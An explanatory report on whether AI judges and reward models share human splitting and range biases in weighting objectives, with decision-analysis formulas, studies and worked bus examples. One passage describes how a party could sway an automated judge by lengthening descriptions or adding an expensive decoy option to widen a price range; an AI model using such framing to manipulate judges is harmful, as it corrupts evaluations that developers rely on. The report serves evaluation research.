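# Testing AI judges and reward models for splitting and range biases

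## Weights, ranges and automated judges: what the question asks

Decision analysis is the study of how to choose between options that differ in several ways, such as cost, safety and comfort, usually by giving each of these objectives a numerical weight. Since the 1970s, experimenters have found two biases in how people set these weights. People give an objective more total weight when it is split into several parts, and they adjust its weight too little when the gap between the best and worst options on that objective grows or shrinks. Language models now do much of this kind of weighing. Developers prompt them to act as judges that score answers or pick the better of two, and train related systems, called reward models, to turn preferences into a single score. Testing whether these systems share the two biases first requires some definitions.

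### One decision, two descriptions

Suppose a town has to choose between two buses. Bus A is safer, while Bus B is cheaper and more comfortable. An official describes the choice to a language-model judge under three headings: safety, cost and comfort. A colleague writes a second version that splits safety into crash protection, braking and fire resistance but leaves cost and comfort unchanged. Bus A is better on all three parts of safety.

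Both documents describe the same buses. If the three parts cover exactly what "safety" covered, the verdict should be the same. But a judge that only counted headings would reverse its verdict, because Bus A wins one heading out of three in the first document and three out of five in the second. Real judges are presumably less crude, but a weaker bias in the same direction would still be enough to change a close decision.

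Decision analysts describe the weighing with the additive value model, which Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, sets out as follows:

v(x) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(xᵢ)

Here x is an option and xᵢ is its level on objective i, such as a price or a braking distance. The function vᵢ turns that level into a value between 0 for the worst level and 1 for the best. The weights wᵢ add up to 1, and each is the importance of moving its objective from worst to best, relative to moving the others from worst to best. The model holds only if the objectives are preferentially independent, which roughly means that the amount of comfort someone would give up for better brakes does not depend on the price. Pöyhönen concedes that analysts often fail to check this. This matters when testing a judge, because a judge that gives good brakes no value on a bus that catches fire is not adding up values,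 and its answers could look like a weighting bias.

### Why a weight needs a range

Calling salary the most important thing about a job doesn't explain how to choose one. Pöyhönen points out that a person who says this would still turn down a job that pays 10 Finnish marks more if it is otherwise worse.

*Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) gives a numerical example. A tenant values a rent cut from $300 to $280 exactly as much as living 5 miles from work instead of 15. Rents vary so widely that the $20 difference covers only 10 points on a 100-point scale, while the 10-mile difference covers 50. For the two changes to count equally, rent must carry five times the weight of distance. If the nearest and farthest apartments are then removed, so that 5 and 15 miles become the ends of the distance scale, the same 10 miles cover all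 100 points. Rent must now carry ten times the weight of distance, even though the tenant's tastes have not changed.

### The two requirements

Both requirements follow from one idea: describing a decision differently must not change how the options compare.

Start with splitting. Safety has weight w, and its three parts have weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. If the two descriptions agree about every bus, then

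w v(safety) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃

A bus at the best level on all three parts is also at the best level on safety, so every v equals 1 and the equation reduces to w = w₁ + w₂ + w₃. The weights of the parts must sum to the weight of the whole, and cost and comfort must keep the weights they had. But if one bus has the best brakes, another has the best fire resistance and none has both, the best overall safety on offer is lower than that of a bus that is best on every part. The range of overall safety is then narrower than the ranges of its parts combined, and the weights of the parts can correctly sum to more than the weight of the whole. An experimenter therefore has to fix the same end points in both descriptions.

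For ranges, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt give the derivation. Let the range of objective 1 change, and let T be the factor by which the value it spans grows or shrinks. A fixed difference between two levels now takes up 1/T as much of the 0-to-1 scale as before, so the weight has to become T × w₁ if that difference is to be worth the same. The weights then no longer sum to 1, and dividing each by the new total corrects this:

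new w₁ = T w₁ / (T w₁ + 1 − w₁)

new wᵢ = wᵢ / (T w₁ + 1 − w₁), for every other objective

With linear values, where each extra euro counts the same, T is the new range divided by the old one. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, describe a cost range that widens from €100,000 to €500,000 when a new option joins the list, so T is 5. If cost had a weight of 0.2 before, its raw weight becomes 1.0, and dividing by the new total of 1.8 gives a new weight of 0.56. This is the full adjustment, even though the new weight is less than three times the old one, because the ratio of cost's weight to each of the other weights grows fivefold.

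Splitting bias occurs when an objective's total weight rises because it appears as several sub-objectives. Range insensitivity occurs when stated weights change less than they should as an objective's range widens or narrows. People typically make only 20 to 40 per cent of the required adjustment, according to Monat (2009) in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*.

A judge that never states a weight can make a related error. Suppose two buses differ in price by €20,000, and a third, far more expensive bus widens the price range by a factor T. In the model, the raw weight on price rises by T and the scaled difference between the first two buses falls by T, so their product stays the same. Renormalising the weights then shrinks every term by the same proportion. If the €20,000 nonetheless counts for more or less once the third bus appears, the judge shows a range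 effect in choice. When a range changes, a consistent judge adjusts its stated weights, often by a lot, but keeps its preference between the same two options.

Monat's car buyer shows how unadjusted weights lead to bad choices. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and compares cars at $16,100, $16,000 and $15,900. If the analyst stretches that $200 gap over the whole scale and keeps the weight at 0.7, the cheapest car wins with 7 points out of 10, even though the most expensive one is the best on fuel economy, performance and style. Monat would change the scale rather than the weight, taking the end points from the buyer's general experience of car prices. On such a scale, a constant weight is correct. So a judge with constant weights is wrong only if those weights refer to the options at hand, and a tester has to make clear that they do.

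### Flat and hierarchical weighting

Objectives and their parts form a tree. In flat weighting, a judge weights all the lowest-level objectives at once. In hierarchical weighting, it weights the branches, then the parts within each branch, and multiplies down. Pöyhönen gives a numerical tree with two branches and five parts. With labels borrowed from the buses, it looks like this:

| Branch | Branch weight | Part | Weight within branch | Final weight |
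|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.70 | Crash protection | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| | | Braking | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| | | Fire resistance | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Cost | 0.30 | Purchase | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| | | Running costs | 0.40 | 0.12 |

A consistent judge asked for flat weights would give the values in the last column directly, and adding them up would give the branch weights. Flat weighting leaves more room for splitting bias, because the judge gives each new part some weight of its own. Under hierarchical weighting, a fourth safety item only divides the 0.70 further, as long as the 0.70 itself stays fixed, but Marttunen and colleagues note that it may change.

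Designers of automated judges face the same choice. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model score each criterion's importance from 1 to 5, then divided each score by the total, which is flat weighting. Three safety criteria scored 4 each would together outweigh one cost criterion scored 5, by 12 to 5. They compared this with combining scores up the tree, keeping the criteria and individual judgments fixed. Flat weighting picked the better of two answers slightly more often, at 73.2 against 72.6 per cent with one judge and 73.0 against 71.3 per cent with another. Such small gaps do not rule out large shifts in weight, because an objective can gain much more influence before many verdicts change.

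### The systems under test

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described the basic formats for automated judging. A judge can grade a single answer, or it can pick the better of two answers or declare a tie. Either format can include a reference solution. The model does all the weighing internally, and a tester has to separate any weighting bias from other known faults, such as favouring longer answers or whichever answer comes first.

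Many judges now work from a rubric, which Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. It matters a great deal who adds up the results. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, distinguish two arrangements. In explicit aggregation the judge checks each criterion separately, and a formula combines the answers:

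score = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it does not. Rubric judges typically give all K criteria the same weight, 1/K, according to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026). Splitting then raises an objective's share by arithmetic alone. Three safety criteria out of five carry 60 per cent of the score whichever model does the checking, and it would be a mistake to call that a bias of the model.

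In implicit aggregation, the judge receives the whole list of criteria, with labels such as "Essential" or "Optional", and returns one rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues got their strongest training results this way. But the model combines the criteria itself and nobody sees the weights it uses, so only an experiment can show whether three criteria on safety count for more than one.

Explicit weights can also misstate how much each criterion counts. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied judges that give each criterion a continuous score, based on the model's relative confidence in "yes" and "no". They show that a criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by the gap in average score between answers that meet it and answers that fail it. With the small open model Mistral-7B as judge, this gap varied widely between criteria, so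 equal weights produced unequal influence. This resembles the problem of ranges, except that the spread comes from the judge's scoring and not from the options. Rescaling the scores to even out the gaps did not help. On one dataset, it cut the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent, partly because it magnified noise.

A reward model has no rubric at all. Its developers take a language model, add a layer that outputs one number, and train it on pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferred. The standard recipe, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) both describe, uses the Bradley–Terry model:

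P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | q) = σ(r(y₁, q) − r(y₂, q)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here q is the prompt and r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. The *Guide* lists the model's assumptions, including that a single number determines preferences, and says that these assumptions often fail in practice.

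The formula contains no weights, so a tester has to infer them from how the score changes when an answer improves on one objective. The score depends only on the prompt and one answer, so a reward model cannot respond to a third option outside its input, and any range has to appear in the prompt or the answer. The same is true of a judge that grades answers one at a time.

### What the writer of a rubric controls

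Whoever writes the rubric decides how finely to divide an objective, and practice varies widely. *RubricRAG* (2026) compares judgments of health answers made with no rubric, with five broad criteria, with 37 criteria shared across many questions, and with criteria specific to each question. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of what can go wrong when all criteria have equal weight. In one, an answer that gets the capital of France wrong outscores a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. In another, a thin answer earns credit three times for a single recommendation.

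Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, took criteria of the form "at least one of the following" or "all of the following" from real medical rubrics, split each into separate items that shared the original points equally, and had the same judge regrade the same answers. Scores on the affected conversations moved by up to 15.9 percentage points, though the ranking of six models stayed the same. This effect is related to splitting bias but distinct from it, because each criterion's total weight did not change. Scores moved because an answer that met one branch of an "at least one of" criterion had earned full points before and now earned only a fraction of them.

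Repetition can also be informative. The method in *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has a model write criteria from several roles, then deletes exact duplicates but keeps similar criteria, on the grounds that agreement between roles can signal importance. A judge could reasonably take three lines on safety as a sign that safety is important to the user. The extra weight would then be an inference from the request, so a fair test must give the judge no reason to make that inference.

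Anyone arguing a case before an automated judge can try to exploit splitting and range biases. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) warns that attributes with longer descriptions may sway a model's choices disproportionately, which people could exploit when framing the options. A seller can also try to widen the price range by mentioning a far more expensive third bus, so that a €20,000 difference looks small. These biases matter more in training, where developers optimise a model against the judge's scores, because giving one objective slightly too much weight can lead the finished system to favour it consistently.

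### Three possible answers

A judge might show the same biases as people, giving an objective more total weight when it is split into parts and adjusting its stated weights too little when ranges change. It might show different biases, such as giving the parts less total weight than the whole or adjusting weights too much when a range changes. Or it might meet both requirements within measurement error.

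Research on other effects suggests that AI judges may have a different bias from people. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models that rated outcomes one at a time weighted gains more heavily than equal losses, the reverse of the human pattern. When the same models made choices, the asymmetry largely disappeared. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the choices of 12 models shifted with context much as people's do, but their sensitivity to price and quality did not follow the human pattern. A judge can therefore reach humanlike verdicts with weights that differ from people's. Even within one judge, stated weights and choices may differ in bias. The judge could state weights that ignore ranges and still choose consistently, because the weights it reports need not be the ones behind its choices.

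## How people's weights respond to splitting and to ranges

Most of the evidence on splitting comes from students setting weights for hypothetical decisions. Marttunen and colleagues found five such experiments, and in all five, students gave different weights to the split and unsplit objectives. Researchers took longer to work out how splitting affects an individual's weights.

### Splitting an objective

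Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked subjects to weight the attributes in value trees. Every tree had three objectives, with three to six attributes in total beneath them. Subjects gave the more detailed parts of a tree significantly more weight, whichever weighting technique the experimenters used. The effect was somewhat smaller when subjects judged whole options and the experimenters derived the weights from those judgments. Judging whole options is the closer human comparison for a reward model, which also scores whole answers.

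Marttunen and colleagues report that the ratio between the highest and lowest weights in this experiment rose considerably as the number of attributes grew, so the subjects did not give every item the same weight.

Warning people about the bias does not remove it. Marttunen and colleagues cite two studies in which participants overweighted split objectives even though they were told not to. In one, some students treated the task as a calculation exercise and tried to minimise the bias, so their weights are weak evidence of how they would weight a real decision. Pöyhönen reports that learning about the method made the biases smaller, but the groups were small and she calls the result preliminary.

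### What averages hide

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, objected that earlier researchers had drawn conclusions about individuals from the average weights of large groups. Such averages tend towards 1/n, where n is the number of items. Suppose a third of bus buyers give safety a weight of 0.8 and give cost and comfort 0.1 each, another third give the 0.8 to cost, and the rest give it to comfort. The average weight is then one third for each objective, although no buyer weights them equally.

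Pöyhönen gives a real example with two branches, one divided into two parts and the other into four. On average, subjects gave the four-part branch about half the weight when they weighted the branches as wholes, and 0.64 when they weighted all six parts together. But one of those subjects was almost perfectly consistent, giving the branch 0.77 the first time and 0.79 the second.

Even so, if the same people weight both trees, a shift in the average means that at least one person's weights shifted, because the averages would be consistent if everyone were. The average doesn't show how many people's weights shifted, or whether some shifted in the opposite direction.

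Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen (2001), in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, looked at individuals and found that dividing an attribute could raise or lower its weight. They attribute this to the fact that people's numbers mostly reflect how they rank the attributes, not how strongly they prefer one to another, and that the analyst then normalises the numbers to add up to 1.

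Splitting an item can lower or raise its total weight, as an invented example shows. An official gives 10 points to the least important item, 20 to the next and 30 to the one after that, whatever the real distances between them. If the true weights are 0.6 for safety and 0.4 for cost, safety gets 20 points and cost gets 10, so safety's weight is 0.67. If safety is then split into parts worth 0.35 and 0.25, cost becomes the top item with 30 points, the parts get 20 and 10, and safety's total weight falls to 0.5. If safety's true weight had been only 0.3, splitting it in two would have raised its weight from 0.33 to 0.5.

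People's weights also depend on the number they start with. In one of Pöyhönen's examples, a person who starts by giving 10 points to the least important of four attributes might answer 10, 20, 40 and 70. Starting with 100 for the most important, the same person might answer 100, 90, 80 and 70. After normalisation, the top attribute has half the weight in the first case and 29 per cent in the second. Having people answer in words instead of numbers doesn't solve the problem. When Pöyhönen and her colleagues changed the ratio behind "strongly more important" from 5 to 2.33, subjects chose the phrase about as often, in 18 per cent of answers compared with 22 per cent before the change.

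### Sixty-one real decisions

Laboratory subjects may not care much about the outcome, so Marttunen and colleagues looked for the same patterns in published decision analyses. They collected 61 environmental and energy applications from 25 countries, with 230 sets of weights. Almost all the analysts had used hierarchical weighting, so these cases provide little evidence about splitting bias in flat weighting, where the experiments had mostly found it.

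Marttunen and colleagues did find a different pattern, which they call the asymmetry bias. In 71 per cent of 103 sets of weights from lopsided trees, the average final weight of a sub-objective was higher in the smallest branch than in the largest. In about a third of the sets, the two branches had roughly equal total weights, as if people had weighted the branches without regard to how much each one contained. If one branch has two sub-objectives, another has five and all seven matter equally, the second branch should get 2.5 times the weight of the first.

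A further check supports the same conclusion. In 20 sets of weights, the most important sub-objective was in a branch that did not have the highest weight. In 17 of them, that branch was the smallest.

The field data are consistent with the experiments but can't replace them, because they don't prove that anyone's weights were wrong. Nobody knows what the participants wanted, and no one weighted the same decision using a differently shaped tree. An analyst might also divide a branch finely because it contains many small concerns, in which case low weights for its parts would be correct.

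Marttunen and colleagues also looked for an equalising bias, a tendency to give all objectives the same weight, and did not find it. Across 96 sets of weights, the lowest weight on a main objective averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43. Only 5 per cent of the sets had nearly equal weights. Even where the main objectives were economic, social and environmental, which people might be inclined to weight equally, the lowest weight exceeded three quarters of the highest in only 5 of 55 sets.

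### How far weights follow a range

To measure how much people adjust a weight when its range changes, researchers use the range sensitivity index (RSI), which von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, developed. It compares the actual adjustment with the required one, using the odds of a weight, w / (1 − w), instead of the weight itself:

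RSI = [odds(observed) − odds(original)] / [odds(required) − odds(original)]

The odds are the ratio of one objective's weight to the combined weight of the others. If that objective's range grows by a factor T and the other ranges stay the same, the required odds are T times the original odds. An RSI of 1 means the person made the full adjustment, and 0 means they made none. A negative value means they moved the weight in the wrong direction, and a value above 1 means they moved it too far.

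In the previous section's example, the cost range grew fivefold. Cost had a weight of 0.2, so its odds were 0.25. The required odds are five times that, or 1.25, which correspond to a weight of 0.56. If someone raises the weight to 0.3, the odds rise to 0.43. That is an increase of 0.18 out of the required 1.00, so the RSI is 0.18. If we used weights instead of odds, the person would seem to have made 28 per cent of the required change.

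In one of the earliest tests, which predates the index, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had students weight the attributes of apartments and of sites for liquefied natural gas plants, then changed the range of one attribute and had them weight the attributes again. They told the students to take ranges into account. Twenty students produced 40 usable pairs of weights. Only 19 of the 40 changes went in the right direction, and only one was exactly right. However, the required changes were small, and random variation in the answers could easily have hidden them. The errors also had little practical effect, since the students' revised weights led to a different winner from the correct weights in just 3 of the 40 cases.

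Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt gave students a deliberately simple problem about three cars, described by fuel economy and car weight. They said that fuel economy counted twice as much as car weight, which gives importance weights of 0.667 and 0.333. They then asked the students to suppose that someone had discovered how to double every car's mileage. If value is linear in each attribute, fuel economy should now count four times as much as car weight, for an importance weight of 0.8. Of the 34 students asked whether the importance weights should change, 24 said no and five gave the exact answer. A second group read instructions explaining that a change was necessary, but these seem to have confused them, since two thirds of their usable answers went in the wrong direction.

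Von Nitzsch and Weber found the bias both when they asked people directly for ratios of importance and when they estimated the weights by regression. People adjusted their weights too little in both cases, but the shortfall was smaller with regression. Monat puts the RSI values from this work between 0.17 and 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. For a 2005 study by Gedenk and Sattler, he lists values from 0.07 to 0.73, with the same mean.

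The failure also occurs in practice. Marttunen and colleagues describe a wind-farm study in which one stakeholder gave a one-point gain in public acceptance, on a ten-point scale, seven times the weight of a €117 million difference in investment costs. This weighting seems more likely to reflect a general judgment that acceptance matters more than money, though it could be a sincere preference.

### Importance, swings and trade-offs

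How much people adjust their weights to ranges depends heavily on how they are asked. Fischer (1995) compared three ways of asking in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*.

Direct weighting simply asks how important each objective is. Nothing in the question requires the person to look at the range.

Swing weighting builds the range into the question. The person imagines an option with the worst level on every objective and picks the objective they would most like to move to its best level. That swing from worst to best gets 100 points. They then rate the other swings against it, and the analyst normalises the points.

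In trade-off weighting, people say how much of one objective they would give up to gain a certain amount of another, and the analyst calculates the weights from their answers instead of asking for weights directly. Suppose a town official would pay €20,000 to move a bus from the worst to the best level of safety, and bus prices span €50,000. With linear values, safety has 0.4 times the weight of price. If the price range grows to €100,000 and the official still names €20,000, the ratio falls to 0.2. The calculation fully adjusts for the wider range, even if the official doesn't notice the change.

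Here are the RSI values that Monat gives for each method, along with what they would mean for the cost weight of 0.2 when its range grows fivefold:

| Method | RSI | New cost weight (0.56 required) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct weights | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Swing weights | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Trade-offs | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.47 to 0.51 |

Fischer's explanation, as Monat reports it, is that the more a task forces people to compare amounts of one attribute with amounts of another, the more closely their weights follow the ranges. This fits the order of the methods, but it doesn't explain why the value for trade-offs doesn't reach 1. In the bus example, a value below 1 would mean that the official named more than €20,000 once the price range widened. The sum seems to depend on the price range, even though the buses are no safer than before.

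Fischer also found that trade-offs gave more weight to the most important attribute than the other two methods did. Sun (2026), in *Cognitive Biases and Mitigation Strategies within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, points out that the usual procedure compares every other attribute with the most important one, which may therefore act as a hidden anchor. Trade-offs handle ranges best, but they may have other biases, so it would be wrong to treat their weights as the true ones.

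### Change the weights or change the scale?

People who keep their weights constant when the range changes may have a wider range in mind than the one they are shown. Monat describes six experiments by Beattie and Baron (1991), five of which showed no effect of range on weights. In the sixth, weights responded substantially to the range. The attributes were leadership and interpersonal skills, measured on arbitrary scales that respondents could not connect with anything they knew. Beattie and Baron thought this response reasonable. Someone who knows what cars cost can judge what $1,000 is worth without seeing a list of three cars, but the meaning of 40 points of "leadership" depends on what other candidates score.

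Monat takes this as support for his "global" scales, which are based on general experience. To test them against swing weighting, he gave 42 students and staff a choice between three cars priced at $22,900, $23,000 and $23,100. The most expensive was clearly the best in every other way, and the cheapest was the worst. With global scales and importance weights, everyone's calculated scores put the cars in the sensible order. With swing weights and scales that ran only from the worst to the best car on offer, 14 per cent of people had scores that put the worst car above the middle one. A similar test with televisions gave 23 per cent, while a third with electric guitars showed hardly any difference between the methods.

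His data also show where swing weighting failed. Among people for whom the two methods agreed about the cars, the median swing weight on price was 0.11. Among those for whom they disagreed, it was 0.33, for a price difference of just $200. The second group had apparently kept thinking about how important price is in general. Even a fairly high RSI may be too low for cases like this. In the earlier example, the buyer gave price a weight of 0.7, but the correct weight for the small price range was 0.18. An RSI of 0.62 would lower the buyer's weight only to 0.51, and the worst car would still win, by 5.07 points to 4.94.

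But Monat chose these cases because they are hard for local scales and easy for global ones. On a scale from $18,000 to $31,000, the three cars score 6.08, 6.15 and 6.23 out of 10 for price, so almost any weights would give the right order. A harder test would use moderate differences that matter. People's end points also varied widely, with the price they considered terrible ranging from $22,000 to $60,000. The weights are correct only if each person judges importance relative to the end points they gave the analyst. Monat thinks people do this subconsciously, but says that this still needs testing. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an "intuitive range" were no better than others, but Monat replies that they never asked people for global end points.

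Swing weights make the range explicit, so the analyst and the subject have the same range in mind. They also work with either local or global scales. Combining them with global scales does not count the range twice in the additive model if the swings run between the global end points, although Monat suspects it would. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had already identified both approaches in 1978. An analyst could drop the word "importance" and ask about steps from worst to best, or keep the word and define ranges that cover all plausible options.

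### Range effects in choice

We cannot predict what people will choose from stated weights that respond too little to a range. Economists have two opposing theories of how ranges affect choices. In focusing theory, people give an attribute more weight when the options differ more widely on it, because big differences attract attention. In relative thinking, they give it less weight in that case, because a fixed difference looks small against a wide range.

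Somerville (2022), in *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, tested the two against each other in a laboratory by varying the prices of high- and low-quality versions of several products. The results favoured relative thinking, since people bought more when price increases widened the range of prices. He estimated that the average participant would pay about 17 per cent more when a seemingly irrelevant option was added.

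A larger and more recent experiment suggests the opposite. Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025), in *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, asked 1,603 people to rank four work contracts. Two contracts stayed the same throughout, one paying 2.20 for 9 tasks and the other 2.70 for 12. The other two widened either the range of wages, to 0.10–4.80, or the range of tasks, to 1–20. Neither change detectably affected the choice between the fixed pair. But when the experimenters added two more kinds of task to every contract, for four attributes in all, people shifted strongly towards whichever fixed contract was better on the attribute with the wide range. People under time pressure showed the same shift with only two attributes.

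Bondi and colleagues conclude that focusing dominates when a choice is complex or people have little spare capacity. This would help reconcile the two literatures, although their simple condition did not reproduce the relative thinking that Somerville found. The number of objectives can evidently change whether there is a range effect, so splitting an objective may also change how people respond to ranges.

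Options between the end points of a range can also affect people's choices. In *A Test of Attribute Normalization via a Double Decoy Effect*, Daviet and Webb (2019) added an option within the existing ranges, and the share of people choosing the target option fell significantly. If only the ranges mattered, the relative popularity of the original options should not have changed.

The two theories also make opposite predictions about splitting an objective into parts. If people treat each part as a separate attribute, each has a narrower range than the whole. Relative thinking then predicts that every difference counts for more and the objective gains influence, while focusing predicts that the parts attract less attention and the objective loses influence. Bondi and colleagues describe an experiment by Dertwinkel-Kalt and co-authors (2022) that fits focusing. Participants agreed to too much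 overtime when the work was spread over several days and the bonus came all at once. Their willingness to work was 22.4 per cent higher than standard discounting models could explain. So people might state a higher total weight for an objective when it is split, but give it less influence when they choose.

### Four explanations

Weber and colleagues explain splitting bias by salience, meaning that attributes spelled out in a tree come to mind more easily. If so, anything else that makes a part more noticeable should also increase its weight, and hiding the parts should remove the effect. Some analysts already work on this assumption. Marttunen and colleagues mention several who withheld the sub-objectives until participants had weighted the main objectives.

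Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, propose that people start by giving every item in a group the same weight (the anchor), then adjust towards what they really think but stop too soon. They collected flat and hierarchical weights from employees of an electric utility, and the results fitted this account. It could explain two biases that seem to conflict. In flat weighting, an objective with more parts gets a higher total because each part starts with the same weight as every other item. In hierarchical weighting, people anchor on equal weights for the branches, so a branch with many parts gets too little weight for what it contains. This would produce the asymmetry bias that Marttunen and colleagues found.

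The failure to find an equalising bias is only weak evidence against anchoring on equal weights. Average weights of 0.15 and 0.43 show that people did not stay at equal weights, but they could have started there and stopped adjusting before reaching 0.05 and 0.60. Testing this would require comparing differently structured versions of the same decision.

The third explanation combines rank-only answers with normalisation. It is the only one of the four that readily explains why splitting lowers some people's weights.

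The last explanation is that splitting bias results from range insensitivity. Suppose safety and cost each have a weight of 0.5, and an analyst divides safety into two equal parts. Moving one part from worst to best is worth half as much as moving all of safety, so each part should have half the weight of cost. Someone who starts from the old one-to-one ratio and makes only 34 per cent of the adjustment will give each part 0.83 times the weight of cost, and safety's total will rise from 0.5 to 0.62. If this account is right, people with the lowest RSI should show the most splitting bias, and questions that make people attend to ranges should reduce both biases. Both do shrink when experimenters derive weights from other judgments instead of asking for them directly. This is suggestive, but confirming the account would require measuring both biases in the same people.

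The four accounts make different predictions:

| Explanation | Total weight after a split, flat weighting | Hierarchical weighting | Choices without stated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | Rises, more so if the parts are prominent | Rises if people see the parts first | Split objective gains influence |
| Equal-weight anchor | Rises towards the objective's share of the listed items | Branch weights drift towards equality, whatever the number of parts | Gains influence only if people also anchor when choosing |
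| Rank-only answers and normalisation | Rises or falls, depending on the ranking and the numbers used | No change if the ranking of the branches stays the same | No effect |
| Range insensitivity | Rises most for people with a low RSI | Little change if people set the branch weights first | No effect from this cause alone |

A gambling experiment helps with the table's last column. In Guhling and Römeis (2026), *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*, 400 people chose between pairs of gambles for real money. A grid showed each possible event as a column whose width was proportional to its probability. The experimenters divided an event into several columns with the same payoffs, leaving its total probability unchanged. This tests an effect related to splitting bias, but it can't establish the size of that bias, because the parts were chances of an outcome rather than objectives and participants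 could see the correct weights. However, nobody had to state a weight, so habits in how people use numbers can't explain the result.

The first split raised the share of people choosing the gamble it favoured by about 19.5 percentage points. A second added 6 or 7 points, and a third added little more. We would expect diminishing returns if people give some weight to each column simply for being there. If there are two columns at first, the divided event has half of them, then two thirds after one split, three quarters after two, and four fifths after three. The observed effect shrank even faster, although shares of choices and weights are not on the same scale.

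When Guhling and Römeis moved some of the new columns to the far right of the grid, the splitting effect shrank by roughly 9 points, which suggests that people gave more weight to what they saw first. In one set of choices, 50.3 per cent picked the favoured gamble before any split, and 75.0 per cent picked it after one split that left the parts side by side. The figure was 80.8 per cent after two splits with one part moved to the right, and 75.5 per cent after a third split with a second part moved.

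## Getting weights out of a language-model judge or a reward model

Experimenters who study people either ask them for weights or infer the weights from their choices. Both methods also work with language-model judges, but they measure different things, and which one a tester needs depends on how developers use the model. If the model only sets the weights of a rubric and a formula adds up the results, any bias in its stated weights carries over directly into the scores. If the model instead reads two answers and picks one, its verdict may not follow the weights it would state, so a tester needs inferred weights to find out whether splitting an objective changes the verdict.

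### Asking for points

The simplest method is to list the objectives and ask the model for a number for each. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) did this for a clinic's appointment schedule. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, played three members of staff. In each role, it rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and overtime from 1 to 9. The 20 ratings for each role and situation were averaged after removing outliers, and each average was divided by the sum of the averages to give a weight.

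The ratings depended on the state of the clinic. When the described average wait was 25 to 40 minutes longer, the rating for waiting time rose by 0.5 to 0.7 points. When the description gave a later time of day and 35 to 55 more minutes of projected overtime, the rating for overtime rose by 1.7 to 3.0 points. This is not range sensitivity, because the descriptions showed a clinic that was doing worse, not a wider set of possible schedules. A tester who widens a range by adding a terrible option could trigger the same reaction and mistake it for range sensitivity.

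The response scale can also keep a judge from changing its weights enough. Suppose a judge uses a scale that ends at 9 and rates cost 4 and safety and comfort 8 each, which gives cost a weight of 0.2. If the cost range grows fivefold, the rating for cost should be 2.5 times that of each of the others, for a weight of 0.56. A judge that leaves safety and comfort at 8 can raise cost only to 9, for a weight of 0.36. Letting the judge use any positive number removes this limit.

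Swing questions also work with judges, and they make clear which range the weights refer to. For the buses, the tester could tell the judge that prices run from €250,000 to €300,000 and stopping distances from 12 to 18 metres, then ask it to assign points to each swing from worst to best.

Suppose the judge gives 100 points to price and 40 to braking. With linear values, the full improvement in braking, from 18 metres to 12, is worth 40 per cent of the €50,000 price range, or €20,000. The tester can check whether the judge picks a bus that stops in 12 metres over one that stops in 18 when the better bus costs less than €20,000 extra.

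### Comparing objectives two at a time

Yang and colleagues argue that models struggle to weight a whole list of criteria at once. In their method, importance-aware criteria weighting, they show a model the user's request and the full rubric, and ask which of two criteria is more important. They ask about each pair in both orders and accept an answer only if it is the same both times. They then set the ratio of the more important criterion's weight to the other's at a fixed number, such as 2. If the answers conflict, or the model rates neither criterion as more important, the ratio is 1.

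Suppose safety beats cost and both beat comfort. With a multiple of 2, the comparisons form this matrix:

| | Safety | Cost | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Cost | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Comfort | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Each entry estimates the row's weight divided by the column's. If every estimate were exact, multiplying the first row by the weights would give

(w₁/w₁)w₁ + (w₁/w₂)w₂ + (w₁/w₃)w₃ = 3w₁

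and the other rows would give 3w₂ and 3w₃. Multiplying by the matrix would make the weights three times as large without changing their proportions. A list of numbers with this property is an eigenvector of the matrix, and the one with the largest scaling factor is the principal eigenvector.

You can find the weights by starting with equal values, multiplying them by the matrix, rescaling the results to add up to 1, and repeating. The first round gives 0.476, 0.333 and 0.190, the second gives 0.496, 0.310 and 0.194, and the weights settle at 0.493, 0.311 and 0.196.

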